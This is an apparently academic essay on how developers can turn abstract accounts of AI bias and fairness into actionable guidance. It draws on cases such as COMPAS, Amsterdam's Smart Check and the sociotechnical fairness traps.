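# Abstract ethics and engineering practice: making concepts of AI bias usable by developers

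## Bias in AI systems and the developers asked to deal with it

Bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic departure of a system's behaviour from some standard, and much of the disagreement about it is over which standard to use. A statistician calls a sample biased when it misrepresents the population it came from. *Bias in the Machine* (Arriagada-Bruneau, 2026) points out that in law, psychology and the social sciences the word usually implies prejudice or unjust treatment. A dataset can therefore represent its population exactly and still encode a prejudice. Fairness is the moral judgement that a system puts nobody at an unjustified disadvantage. Developers, the engineers and data scientists who design, train, test or maintain a system, have to turn that judgement into software.

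A small team in a city's welfare department might be asked to build a model that selects benefit applications for investigation. Management requires the model to be fair and wants the design by the end of the month. By then, the team has to decide whether to use ten years of applications or only those since the eligibility rules last changed. It also has to choose a target variable, the outcome the model will predict, which could be an investigator's finding of an error or the city's later recovery of money. Finally, it has to set a threshold, the score above which an application goes to an investigator. Each choice changes who is investigated, but the instruction to be fair doesn't specify which options to choose.

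The Rainforest Journalism Fund carries an account by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* of Smart Check, a model Amsterdam tested and then scrapped. The city revised the model after tests showed biased results, but some biases remained in a live pilot, including one against women. This happened even though city officials followed emerging best practice and spent a great deal of time and money, according to the same account. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page lists three separate assessments, including one for data protection and one for human rights, and gives September 2023 as the end date.

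### How a predictive system comes about

A predictive system learns from past cases. Each case consists of features, the facts available when the prediction is made, and a label, the recorded outcome. Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The finished model then scores new cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

Before developers can build a model, somebody has to turn a goal into a question that data can answer. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives an unusually detailed account of this step, called problem formulation, based on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team in the United States. A subsidiary given the name CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and its project manager asked for better "quality" leads. The business staff agreed that a good lead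 was one a particular dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their lending decisions, so the team looked for something else to predict. Credit scores seemed promising, but CarCorp could not lawfully obtain exact scores without the borrowers' consent, and had only approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads. Market analysis and word of mouth then suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a borrower's chances, so the team tried to predict whether a person's score was above 500. Many of the recorded ranges straddled that figure, the model did little better than chance on those leads, and the company halted the project.

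The project team had replaced lead quality with financeability, then with dealers' decisions, and finally with a credit score. Passi and Barocas observe that practitioners negotiate such translations as they work, rarely with explicit moral reasoning. Had this model worked, CarCorp would have treated everyone with a score below 500 as a poor lead, including people to whom some dealer would have lent, without anyone having decided that this was fair.

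The later stages involve choices of the same kind. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, follow them in order:

- In data collection, developers pick a population and the features and labels to record, or more often take over an existing dataset. Data gathered through a smartphone app will contain too few older and poorer people.
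- In preparation, they split the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set that they hold back until the end.
- In model development and testing, they choose a measure of performance. A single accuracy figure can conceal poor results for a small group.
- After testing, they set the threshold that converts a probability into a yes or a no.
- In deployment, the model meets people who may differ from those in the data, and officials who may put its scores to uses the developers never tested.

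Knowing the stage at which a problem arose helps developers fix it. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague tries the same remedy on a hiring model that seldom recommends women, but nothing changes. More data helped the smile detector because its training set had too few women, whereas the hiring model was trained on human ratings of candidates instead of their actual ability, and more ratings from the same source only repeated the pattern.

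### Proxies

The ratings in the hiring example are a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for something else. Target variables are very often proxies, because the thing of interest was never recorded or cannot be observed. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of creditworthiness, for which the proxy is the probability of a missed loan payment. Similarly, high sales figures serve as a proxy for being a "good" employee, and arrests serve as a proxy for crime.

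With plenty of data, a noisy proxy does limited damage unless its errors differ between groups. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same conduct leads to arrest more often there, and a model that predicts arrests will rate the residents as more dangerous than they are. A developer cannot see this error from the performance figures alone because, as Passi and Barocas explain, the test labels come from the same process as the training labels, so the figures measure how well the model predicts arrest.

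Features can also be proxies. Where people of different races live in different districts, a postcode carries information about race, and a model can keep using that information after the developer deletes the race column. Deleting the column may therefore accomplish very little, though it is an obvious first step for a team told to be fair.

*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose a proxy. The interviewees started from the data they had, tried a target, looked at the results and tried another, whereas most textbook advice is to start from a concept and design a way to measure it. They weighed validity (whether the target captures the concept) against predictive performance, simplicity, cost, and how easily the definition would transfer to another school or clinic. They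 tended to compromise on validity. Several had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance; one would proceed only if the model reached 0.7 on a common ranking measure, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample is small and came from the researchers' own professional networks, so it cannot show how common this practice is, though it does fit what happened at CarCorp.

### Five rates

Disputes about biased predictions are about a few rates, which can be defined with a small example. Suppose 100 people apply for a benefit and 20 of them are not entitled to it. The model flags 24 applications, 12 from people who are not entitled and 12 from people who are.

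The base rate is the share of people who have the outcome in question, here 20 percent. The selection rate is the share the model flags, 24 percent. The false positive rate is the share of entitled people the model wrongly flagged, 12 of 80, or 15 percent. The false negative rate is the share of people not entitled whom the model failed to flag, 8 of 20, or 40 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged applications that were correctly flagged, 12 of 24, or 50 percent.

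Two of these figures are based on the same twelve wrongly flagged people. An entitled applicant has a 15 percent chance of being investigated needlessly, and an investigator who opens a flagged file has a 50 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. Both figures are correct, and a developer can make the system look mild or harsh by choosing which one to report. Lowering the threshold would catch more people who are not entitled, but it would also flag more people who are. A fairness metric computes a rate like these separately for two groups and compares the results.

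### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over such comparisons concerns COMPAS, the Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, a product of the US company Northpointe. It scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, with 1 to 4 counted as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Courts elsewhere consulted it at sentencing, although its co-designer Tim Brennan testified that he had not designed it for that. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the investigation that began the dispute in May 2016, describes a Wisconsin case in which a judge who had seen a man's scores threw out a plea deal for a year in county jail and gave him two years in state prison. The judge reduced the sentence to eighteen months after Brennan's testimony.

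The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, and race is not among them. The company, now called equivant, maintains in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the other items assess a defendant's needs.

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the Broward scores through a public records request and checked who was arrested again within two years. It counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk". The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* give the following rates.

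| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (scored medium or high) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on error rates. Among defendants who had no new arrest, COMPAS had rated black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had more often rated white defendants as low risk. Northpointe pointed to predictive value, which is what a judge reading the score needs to know. A higher-risk score was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups. The company, now called equivant, rejected the conclusion of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that an unbiased scoring rule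 should be expected to produce unequal error rates when the groups' scores are distributed differently.

Northpointe also objected to the cut-off, arguing that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positives. ProPublica had taken the grouping from the company's own guide, which says that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* adds that the gap widened to three to one when only high scores were counted, so the cut-off did not create the disparity. This does not settle which rate ought to be equal, and when base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot in general equalise all of them.

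ProPublica itself confused the denominators when it wrote, in a reply to the company that developed COMPAS, that 45 percent of black higher-risk defendants had been misclassified. The 45 percent is the share of black defendants with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37 percent of black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants had no new arrest, so the error rate ProPublica mistakenly described was slightly higher for white defendants.

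Both sides also used arrests to measure reoffending. If police in Broward arrested black residents more readily for the same conduct, policing produced part of the difference in base rates on which Northpointe's defence depends, and ProPublica's error rates are inaccurate too. A Northpointe developer told to make COMPAS fair could have shown nearly equal predictive values and reported the task complete, while a colleague looking at the false positive rates would have said that most of the work remained.

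### Principles, and the complaint about them

During this debate, institutions were publishing their own ethical expectations for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines, 88 percent of them released after 2016. Companies and government agencies produced the largest shares. A principle here is a general moral commitment that does not specify what a particular project must do. They grouped the contents under eleven principles: transparency (in 73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60), privacy (47), beneficence (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

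No principle appeared in all 84 documents, and the agreement is looser than the counts suggest. The reviewers' category of "justice and fairness" included the prevention of bias, respect for diversity, access to the benefits of AI and the right to challenge a decision. The documents also diverged on how to put the principles into practice, and Jobin and colleagues concluded that many principles had no clear connection to the requirements needed to realise them. Only three documents named developers or designers as their specific audience. Developers were somewhat less neglected than that figure suggests, since 27 other documents addressed several groups at once and 24 addressed the issuer's own members or staff, who at a technology company would include developers.

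Critics still complain that AI ethics frameworks do not reach practice. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put the number of frameworks in the hundreds and find little evidence that they have changed how anyone designs AI systems. They suspect commercial pressure, since developers in several surveys say they have to put performance and innovation first. However, they rely on earlier critics and do not compare design decisions before and after a framework appeared. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that nobody has shown much of an effect, but not the stronger claim that there was none.

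Scholars who study bias as a concept have gone well beyond lists of principles. Arriagada-Bruneau argues that bias arises from the institutions and social relations around a system, so developers are wrong to treat it as an isolated flaw in a dataset or model. She recommends asking who shaped the system, under what conditions and in whose interests. She still considers technical remedies essential for addressing concrete harms. The welfare team could accept all of this and still not know where to set the threshold on the last day of the month.

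Why are conceptual accounts of bias, even good ones, so hard for developers to use? What kind of method could help them apply such an account to a decision about data, target or threshold? The method would have to be definite enough for a team with a deadline, and cases that are unacceptable under the original concept would have to remain unacceptable under the method.

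## What abstract, actionable and intermediate guidance are

Abstract guidance leaves out the particulars of the case, and engineers are not the first to object to this. In *Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics* (1987), the philosopher Onora O'Neill observes that Burke, Bentham, Hegel and Marx, who seldom agreed, all criticised certain ethical theories for being too abstract. The complaint conflates several properties, since guidance may be general, vague, contested or dependent on a theory. Each needs a different fix, so a team that mistakes one for another can work hard on its guidance and still be unable to use it.

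### Four ways of being abstract

Guidance is general when it covers many cases, which is often harmless. "Test the model on data not used in training" applies to both a welfare system and a smile detector, and any developer knows how to follow it. Generality causes trouble when the right choice depends on facts that the guidance omits. Specification fixes this by adding who does what, when and how, while still serving the original norm. For the welfare team, "avoid needless investigations" might become "before launch, the lead developer reviews 200 flagged files with an experienced investigator and reports how many applicants were entitled to their benefits".

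In *Ethics as a service*, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) defend general principles by comparing them to a constitution, which people don't criticize for failing to regulate medical appliances. The comparison is only partly fair, because a constitution comes with a legislature that writes detailed law and courts that interpret it, while a developer with a list of principles usually has no equivalent of either.

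Vague guidance has borderline cases. "Don't train on outdated records" clearly rules out records from before the eligibility rules changed and clearly allows last month's, but there may be no natural cutoff between them. The fix is to draw a line, such as three years, and accept that it is a little arbitrary. Writers on AI ethics also use "vague" more loosely. Morley and colleagues apply it to the statement "AI systems may be discriminatory", but a sharper boundary around "discriminatory" would not help a developer much. The statement is too general, with no mention of which system might discriminate, against whom or how.

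A concept is contested when people who understand it well disagree about its proper use. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that for some concepts, including art and democracy, this disagreement is endless but doesn't come from confusion. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles. Play never stops, there are no points or official judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls mainly for speed, others for direction or spin. Each team's supporters call it the champions and try to convert others to their idea of good bowling as well as to their team.

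Gallie set five conditions for a concept of this kind. The concept must credit somebody with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity. New circumstances must be able to change what counts as achieving it, in ways nobody can predict. Finally, each party must know that others contest its use of the concept and must have some understanding of their criteria.

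Fairness seems to meet all of these conditions. Equal error rates, accurate scores, consistent procedure and the chance to appeal are all parts of treating people fairly, and reasonable people rank them differently. Gallie foresaw the objection that the parties may be using one word for two things, in which case separate names would end the dispute. In the COMPAS dispute, error rates and predictive values had separate names from the start, and either side could calculate both. They still disagreed, because each took its own figure to show whether the scores treated black defendants justly. Gallie replied that the parties contest a single concept if they all derive their practice from a shared exemplar, a team or tradition that everyone accepts as showing how to play. The exemplar of a fair prediction is less obvious. Anti-discrimination law is a candidate, but it differs between countries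 and people dispute it too. Fairness is certainly contested, but whether it is *essentially* contested in Gallie's sense needs more argument.

A more precise definition cannot settle a dispute over a contested concept, because it will be one party's definition. A team can still choose a reading, give its reasons and let the people affected object. *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (2017) argues that a system can be fair only if the chosen fairness construct is justified in context and affected parties have a way to assent or dissent. This is demanding, and collecting objections does not settle them. Someone would still have to decide between applicants who want fewer investigations and residents who want less fraud.

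The last property, dependence on a theory, means that only people who know the theory can use the guidance. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, advise developers to consider "interpretive flexibility", "relevant social groups" and "closure". These terms come from a school of sociology that studies how technologies take shape, and they have fairly definite meanings. A developer who hasn't read the sociology will not guess, for example, that closure is the point at which the groups that matter regard a problem as solved, which can happen without anyone solving it. An organisation can teach its developers the theory, add someone to the team who already knows it, or translate it into questions that anyone can answer. Translation is probably the cheapest option and the most likely to lose some of the meaning.

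Treating a contested concept as merely vague is especially harmful. According to the encyclopedia article *Essentially contested concept*, people disagree about the core of such a concept, not just its borderline cases. Two people who argue over whether a man with thinning hair is bald will agree about almost everyone else, so they lose little by picking a cut-off. By contrast, ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about the whole system. If a manager had ended their argument by picking a number, it would have looked like a technical detail even though it decided the moral question. Contested concepts also need some line-drawing because, as Gallie notes, they are persistently vague, and a person's proper use of one today doesn't reliably predict their next use of it. But a team has to choose an interpretation of the concept before it can sensibly draw the line.

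Mismatched repairs may also explain a finding about tools meant to turn principles into practice. Morley and colleagues conclude that almost all of these tools are either too flexible, so that developers can pick whatever interpretation suits them, or too strict, so that one interpretation is imposed where society has no consensus. They look for a "Goldilocks" level of abstraction in between. But a tool can be too flexible and too strict at once, which doesn't fit the single scale from abstract to concrete that "Goldilocks" suggests. For example, a software library that computes one fairness metric is too strict about a contested concept and too flexible about the particular case, because it leaves open which groups to compare and which decision matters.

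### Omitting truths and assuming falsehoods

O'Neill (2015) argues in *Constructivisms in Ethics*, an address she gave in 1988, that many complaints about abstraction are misdirected. Abstraction leaves out something true so that the reasoning does not depend on it, whereas idealisation assumes something false. All language abstracts, because no description is complete, and people admire highly abstract reasoning in mathematics and pay well for it in accountancy. Idealised reasoning is more dangerous because it applies only to people who live up to the ideal.

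O'Neill's main example is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, in which imaginary parties choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their particular desires. She argues that, besides leaving out these desires, Rawls assumes that people and their desires are independent of one another, which is false of all human beings. A theory with this premise appears to apply to everyone but covertly favours one sort of person.

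The same thing can happen in a welfare department. Suppose applicants can appeal against an investigation within two weeks. A risk analysis that leaves out applicants' circumstances has abstracted from those circumstances. If the analysts then count every wrongly flagged applicant as unharmed because the applicant could have appealed, they assume that all of these applicants can understand the letter, find the time and face an official. Those who can't will bear errors that the analysts treat as corrected. O'Neill's test for such arrangements is whether the people affected, including the ignorant and the weak, could really have refused or renegotiated them.

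Philosophers dispute the distinction between abstraction and idealization. Holly Lawford-Smith objects that leaving a property out amounts to asserting its absence, so abstractions are false too. Hope (2016) quotes and rejects this objection in *Idealization, Justice, and the Form of Practical Reason*. Favara answers in *Abstraction and Idealization* that describing people by some of their properties doesn't deny that they have others. This seems right. For example, a table with no race column does not assert that the applicants have no race. But a developer who concludes from the missing column that race cannot affect the scores is making an assertion, which is false if postcodes carry information about race.

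Favara nevertheless considers O'Neill's distinction unhelpful as a method. Anything has endlessly many true descriptions, and a rule against false premises does not determine which truths to keep. That depends on the purpose. Average height, for example, is irrelevant to a discussion of justice. *Idealization and Abstraction in Models of Injustice* (2020) reaches a similarly negative conclusion after studying formal models of injustice. For guidance on bias, Favara's objection matters more than the one about hidden negations. Once a team notices an idealisation, it can often drop the false assumption or restrict the guidance to people for whom it is true. Deciding which truths a model or a rule may leave out is harder, and engineers have to do this as often as ethicists do.

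### The engineers' abstractions

Computer science students learn abstraction early. They describe a system as a black box, defined by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and ignore the rest. Selbst and colleagues argue that this habit misleads researchers working on fair machine learning. In their view, fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and a model is only one part of such a system. They describe five "traps" that result from overlooking this.

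The Framing Trap is the failure to model the whole system over which fairness is supposed to hold. Their example is a tool that scores defendants before trial and comes with a guarantee about racial disparity at given thresholds. Judges decide who is detained, and they do not follow the scores consistently. Suppose the tool rates 30 percent of black and 30 percent of white defendants as high risk, and a judge detains all of the high-risk black defendants but only half of the high-risk white ones, and releases everyone else. The scores meet the guarantee, but black defendants are twice as likely to be detained. Leaving out the judge is a harmless abstraction if the guarantee covers only scores. But anyone who reads it as a guarantee about detention is falsely assuming that judges follow the scores, which O'Neill would call an idealisation.

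Splitting a system into parts creates a similar problem. *Science and Technology Studies*, an online teaching text about the traps, warns that components that seem fair in isolation do not necessarily make a fair system. For example, two hiring filters might each pass 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. If the same 50 men pass both filters but only 25 women do, an employer who requires both will accept men at twice the rate of women, a disparity that a developer would miss by testing each filter separately.

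The Portability Trap is the reuse of a solution in a social setting that it doesn't suit. Programmers value code that works anywhere, and machine learning encourages this by grouping problems by type of task, so that predicting a loan default and predicting a new crime are both "classification". Selbst and colleagues cite a well-regarded paper that describes a "fair wrapper" for any classifier. They warn that fairness concerns can differ too much for a system to move safely even between two court districts. They also cite an older case, studied by the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, in which light bulbs and generators developed in France failed in West Africa. The designers had not considered how villagers might share a generator, or how people metered and paid for electricity.

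Developers fall into the Formalism Trap when they treat a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, but firing her for a lawful reason produces the same outcome, so a metric that measures only outcomes cannot distinguish the two. Developers also cannot choose between competing metrics on mathematical grounds alone, because which error matters most depends on the setting. In a hiring screen, a false negative excludes a candidate and a false positive gives the employer a little extra work, whereas in criminal justice a false positive may keep someone locked up. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) describes a literature that moves from one metric to another in search of a perfect fit for each situation, which suggests that researchers have kept searching despite the criticism.

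The Ripple Effect Trap is overlooking how a new tool also changes the people around it. Criminal courts punish for at least seven reasons, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A risk score at sentencing addresses only one, keeping dangerous people off the streets, and a judge who sees a number for that purpose and none for the others may come to give that purpose more weight. Selbst and colleagues also cite a study of two otherwise identical hospitals that acquired CT scanners. Though the scanners' designers had not intended it, the machines became a resource in an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians over who could run them and interpret the results.

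The remaining error, the Solutionism Trap, is to overlook that the best solution may involve no technology. A team that starts with a model and gradually adds social context never asks whether to build the model. Selbst and colleagues wonder whether "failure to appear", the outcome that pre-trial tools usually predict, is a proxy for being poor. If people miss hearings because they cannot afford the journey, a court might achieve more by paying their fares than by predicting their absence, and a better model would not reveal this.

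Selbst and colleagues support these arguments about a research programme with well-chosen cases, but they did not count how often working teams make each mistake. They accept that developers need abstraction and cannot design for every social contingency. They advise drawing the boundary of the system around at least one technical element and one social element, such as an institution or a possible human action, and making clear which parts the claim of fairness covers.

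Ethicists and engineers therefore conflict partly because their work is abstract in different ways. A scholar's account of bias omits the column names, the threshold and the deadline, while a developer's model omits the judge, the appeal and the policing that produced the labels. Each finds the other's work abstract and is right about what it leaves out. A request to make guidance "more concrete" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean adding either kind of detail. Turning an account of unjust policing into a metric supplies the details the developer lacked, but may remove the details about policing that made the account valuable.

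### When guidance is actionable

Many moral philosophers have a complaint similar to the developers': they hold that a moral theory must be false if it cannot guide anyone's choices. In *Making Morality Work* (2018), Holly Smith asks what makes a theory usable. Graham (2019) sets out her definition in his review of the book. A moral principle prescribes actions because they have some feature. A person can use the principle to decide what to do if she believes that an action is open to her and would have that feature, and if she would derive a prescription from those beliefs if she wanted one. Take the principle "let no group's false positive rate exceed 15 percent". A developer can use it if she believes she could raise the threshold, believes this would bring every group's rate down to 15 percent or less, and would conclude that she should raise it.

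Smith calls this the core sense of usability, which allows the beliefs to be wrong. The extended sense also requires them to be true. A developer whose records put many applicants in the wrong group can use the principle in the core sense and still violate it.

Error, ignorance and uncertainty all make a moral theory harder to apply. Smith accepts that people in error will sometimes misapply a correct theory. For ignorance and uncertainty she proposes a code with two levels. The upper level states what makes an action right. The lower level is a ranked list of decision guides, and a person follows the highest-ranked guide she can use. The first guide repeats the criterion of rightness. The second is to maximise expected moral value, which means weighting how right or wrong each option might be by its probability of being so. Lower guides are for people who know less, and the last one permits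 any action.

A short ladder of this kind would suit the welfare team, with each lower level easier to carry out but further from what the top level is meant to protect. The top level might require equal false positive rates between groups. To calculate these rates, the team must know how many applicants in each group were entitled, including those the model never flagged, but the city investigates only flagged files. The next level would be to investigate a random sample of all applications and estimate the rates from that. If the department refuses to pay for a sample, the team could use the investigated files to compare how often flagged applicants in each group turn out to be entitled, and record that the false positive rates remain unknown.

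Graham raises two difficulties with Smith's proposal. First, someone may be unsure how to rank the guides. Smith answers with further rankings for ranking the guides, and then rankings of those, but Graham suspects that uncertainty grows with each level. Second, he finds Smith's definition of usability too strict because it requires full belief about what an action would do. Suppose all he knows is that pressing a button has a 50% chance of doing some good and otherwise does nothing. He can surely use a principle of maximising good to decide to press it, but by Smith's definition he cannot. Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, argues more broadly that no moral theory is universally usable in the sense most relevant to action, even by people who know all the normative facts.

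These objections are less serious for developers than for moral theory. A project needs guidance that a particular team can use by a particular date, not guidance that every possible person could use in every state of doubt. An organisation can also stop the regress by appointing someone to settle the ranking, which a moral theory cannot do. Graham's complaint about full belief still applies, however, because developers work with estimates all the time, and a standard that required certainty would count almost any instruction about error rates as unusable.

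Adapted in this way, usability comes to five conditions. Guidance is actionable for a developer when:

- She understands it. She can say what would count as following it, and a colleague would say much the same.
- She can get the facts it calls for, accurately enough and before the decision is due.
- The act is within her authority. She may be free to move the threshold but not to rewrite the eligibility rules.
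- It separates the options at hand. "Use a reliable model" does not help her choose between two models that are equally reliable.
- Someone can check afterwards whether she complied.

The first four conditions have rough counterparts in Smith's definition, though authority is narrower than ability. A developer with the password to a production system can change the system but may have no right to do so. Checking has no counterpart, because Smith considers a person deciding for herself. A developer decides on behalf of an organisation, about people who will never meet her and who need more than her word. Morley and colleagues point out that when developers set the terms on which a tool diagnoses unfairness, the chance of objective criticism is easily lost. They also observe that many tools diagnose problems without prescribing what to do about them. A program that reports that a dataset is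 biased but gives little help with what to do next may meet every condition except the fourth.

Since the conditions mention a particular person, guidance can be actionable for one reader and useless to another. In *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Stix (2021) uses the word with governments in mind. Her main case is a set of ethics guidelines from an expert group that advised the European Commission. The guidelines had considerable effect on policy, and their seven key requirements became the basis for the legal obligations on high-risk systems that the Commission proposed in 2020. The requirements were enough for the officials drafting that proposal, but a developer still had to work out what to do. The expert group evidently did not expect companies to manage with the requirements alone, since it had attached an assessment list and "toolboxes" of technical and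 non-technical methods. It tested the list through two surveys and 50 day-long interviews with companies, though such a list may still not work.

### Fidelity and usability

An intermediate framework is a method that connects an ethical theory to individual decisions. It has to pass tests of usability and fidelity. Usability is the extent to which the instructions it produces meet the five conditions. Fidelity is the extent to which those instructions still rule out the cases that are wrong under the original concept. People who interpret a contested concept differently condemn different cases, so a fidelity test needs to state which interpretation it uses. It should also check that the instructions don't rule out much that the concept permits, because otherwise "reject every model" would score perfectly.

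Researchers in interaction design, who study how people use digital products, have long worked at a similar level. They describe "intermediate-level knowledge", which is more general than any one product but narrower in scope than a theory. One form is the strong concept, a design idea about how people behave with a product over time that can be reused across applications. In social navigation, for example, people find their way through information by following what others have done, as online shoppers do when they look at what other customers bought. *Generative Theories of Interaction* describes a related form, which derives concepts and actionable principles for designers from an empirically based scientific theory.

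This work shows that knowledge between theory and product can be debated and improved, and isn't just a weaker version of the theory. It doesn't supply the fidelity test. A strong concept succeeds if it helps designers think of good products, and a designer who ignores a strong concept such as social navigation has done nothing wrong. Ethical guidance also has to rule things out. A framework that inspired a team to think about inequality but left it free to launch any system it liked would fail as ethical guidance, even if it was fairly successful as design knowledge.

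Three instructions show how far apart the two tests can come.

| | "Be fair" | "Understand how racial inequality is structured" | "Keep the ratio of selection rates above 0.8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood | Familiar word, conflicting readings | By people who know the theory | Yes, once someone says what counts as selection |
| Facts available | Unclear which facts matter | In part | Yes, if the team has group data |
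| Within authority | Depends on the reading | Studying is, acting on it may not be | Usually |
| Separates options | No | Not by itself | Yes |
| Can be checked | No | Barely | Yes |
| Fidelity | Complete but empty | High for the theory, low for the instruction | Low |

The instruction "be fair" has perfect fidelity simply because it repeats the concept of fairness. It rules out whatever the concept rules out, but the developer has to work out what that is. It fails on usability mainly because it is both general and contested.

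The instruction "Understand how racial inequality is structured" directs developers to facts that a metric would miss, such as the policing that shapes arrest records. Someone who knows the relevant theory could recognise that a proposed target repeats an old injustice. But the instruction requires only understanding, so a team could follow it fully and still build the model it had planned, even though that model might be unjust according to the theory. Theories of inequality may still yield usable guidance if somebody derives requirements from them.

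The ratio is easy to use. If a hiring model recommends 30 of 100 men and 27 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.9 and the model passes, which anyone with those four numbers can check. But understanding the ratio also requires knowing which outcome counts as selection. Suppose the welfare model flags 3 percent of one group and 5 percent of another. If being flagged counts as selection, the ratio is 0.6 and the model fails. If not being flagged counts as selection, the ratio is 95 to 97, or about 0.98, and the model passes. A developer given only the threshold can therefore decide whether the model passes by choosing which outcome to count.

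Its fidelity is much worse. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 people in each group are qualified. If a model recommends all 40 qualified men and 40 women picked at random, only about 16 of those women will be qualified. The ratio is a perfect 1.0, but the model has rejected about 24 qualified women and no qualified men. Few people would call this fair. The figure of 0.8 comes from American employment guidelines, where, as Selbst and colleagues note, it is only the first step of a legal inquiry. Developers who treat it as the whole test have therefore also misread its source.

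An instruction can do better on both tests at once. For the hiring model described earlier, which learned from human ratings that undervalued women, a framework might include this instruction: "Before training, have two people who cannot see the applicants' names or sex re-rate 100 old applications. If women do clearly better in the new ratings, do not use the old ones as the target." A developer can understand this, can probably arrange it within a week or two, and will then know whether the target is acceptable. Someone still has to define "clearly better", and the raters may share a prejudice against careers that are more common among women. But unlike the ratio, the instruction keeps the idea that past judgements of people may themselves have been unjust.

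Translation can also lose part of a concept. Nolan's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems*, part of a toolkit from the UN children's agency UNICEF, turns the five traps into questions for practitioners. Under the Framing Trap, developers are to check whether their outcome variables are proxies for the outcome they really want, and whether there is evidence of existing bias in them. These are good questions, and much easier to use than an abstract account of sociotechnical systems. But the central example of the trap was a judge who departs from the score, and a team could answer both questions conscientiously without thinking about the judge. Adding a question about who acts on the output and how often they overrule it would restore much of what was lost and keep the guidance almost as easy to use.

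### Whether actionable guidance can include not building

A standard of actionability could favour whoever wants the system built, because it could rule out the advice not to build it. Developers are hired to build things, and few of them can cancel a project. If guidance counts only when the act is within the developer's authority, "don't build this" fails the third condition, and a framework that screens its advice this way will produce suggestions for improving systems that should not exist. Selbst and colleagues hold that there are such systems. Where the meaning of fairness is politically contested or shifting, they argue, a model may be unable to capture how it changes, and where a system relies on things that nobody can measure, there should be heavy resistance to introducing it at all. A definition of actionable guidance that excluded this advice would repeat the Solutionism Trap.

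Whether advice is actionable depends on who receives it, and somebody usually does have the authority to follow it. A head of department or a city council can act on "don't build this" more easily than on most advice about fairness, because the instruction is clear, it separates two real options, and anyone can see whether the city complied. Amsterdam did eventually scrap Smart Check. A framework can therefore keep the advice by addressing it to someone who can act on it, and can give the developer an instruction she can follow, such as "If no available target passes the re-rating test, report this in writing to the head of department before training begins, and recommend stopping."

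This reply works only if stopping is among the options from the beginning. The fourth condition concerns the options at hand, so if a manager has asked the team to choose between three models, guidance can distinguish perfectly between them without addressing whether to use any of them. Whoever applies the framework needs to add "no model" to the list, along with the department's current practice, which may itself be unfair.

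The reply still fails in some cases, because the person with authority is not listening or because no single person has it. One firm may be able to abandon a product that its competitors will sell anyway. Advice against the whole line of products is then not actionable for anyone in the firm, though it may be correct. One position Smith discusses, and the one Graham prefers, is that when people cannot use a true moral theory, the deficiency is in them and not in the theory. A developer in that firm who concludes that the product should not exist has learned something true about her work, even if she can only decide whether to say so and whether to stay at the firm.

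## Three conceptions of bias and what each asks of a developer

A developer has to know which concept of bias an instruction came from to check whether the instruction is faithful to it. Researchers use at least three conceptions. On the statistical conception, bias is a consistent error in an estimate. On the norm-relative conception, it is a systematic departure from a norm, which may be statistical, legal or moral. On the structural conception, it is the reproduction of an inequality that social institutions have produced. The same system can be biased on one conception and unbiased on another, as was a widely used health-care algorithm in the United States.

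### Statistical error

Statisticians define the bias of an estimation method as the difference between its average result, over many samples, and the true value, so bias excludes errors that average out. Suppose a district has 100 sick residents. A survey method whose results average 105 has a bias of 5, even if every result is between 104 and 106. A method whose results range from 80 to 120 but average 100 has no bias, though a single survey may be off by as much as 20.

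This kind of bias is not always bad. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, point out that statistical methods often benefit from bias and sometimes need it. A learning algorithm cannot predict anything about new cases unless it prefers some patterns over others that fit the same data.

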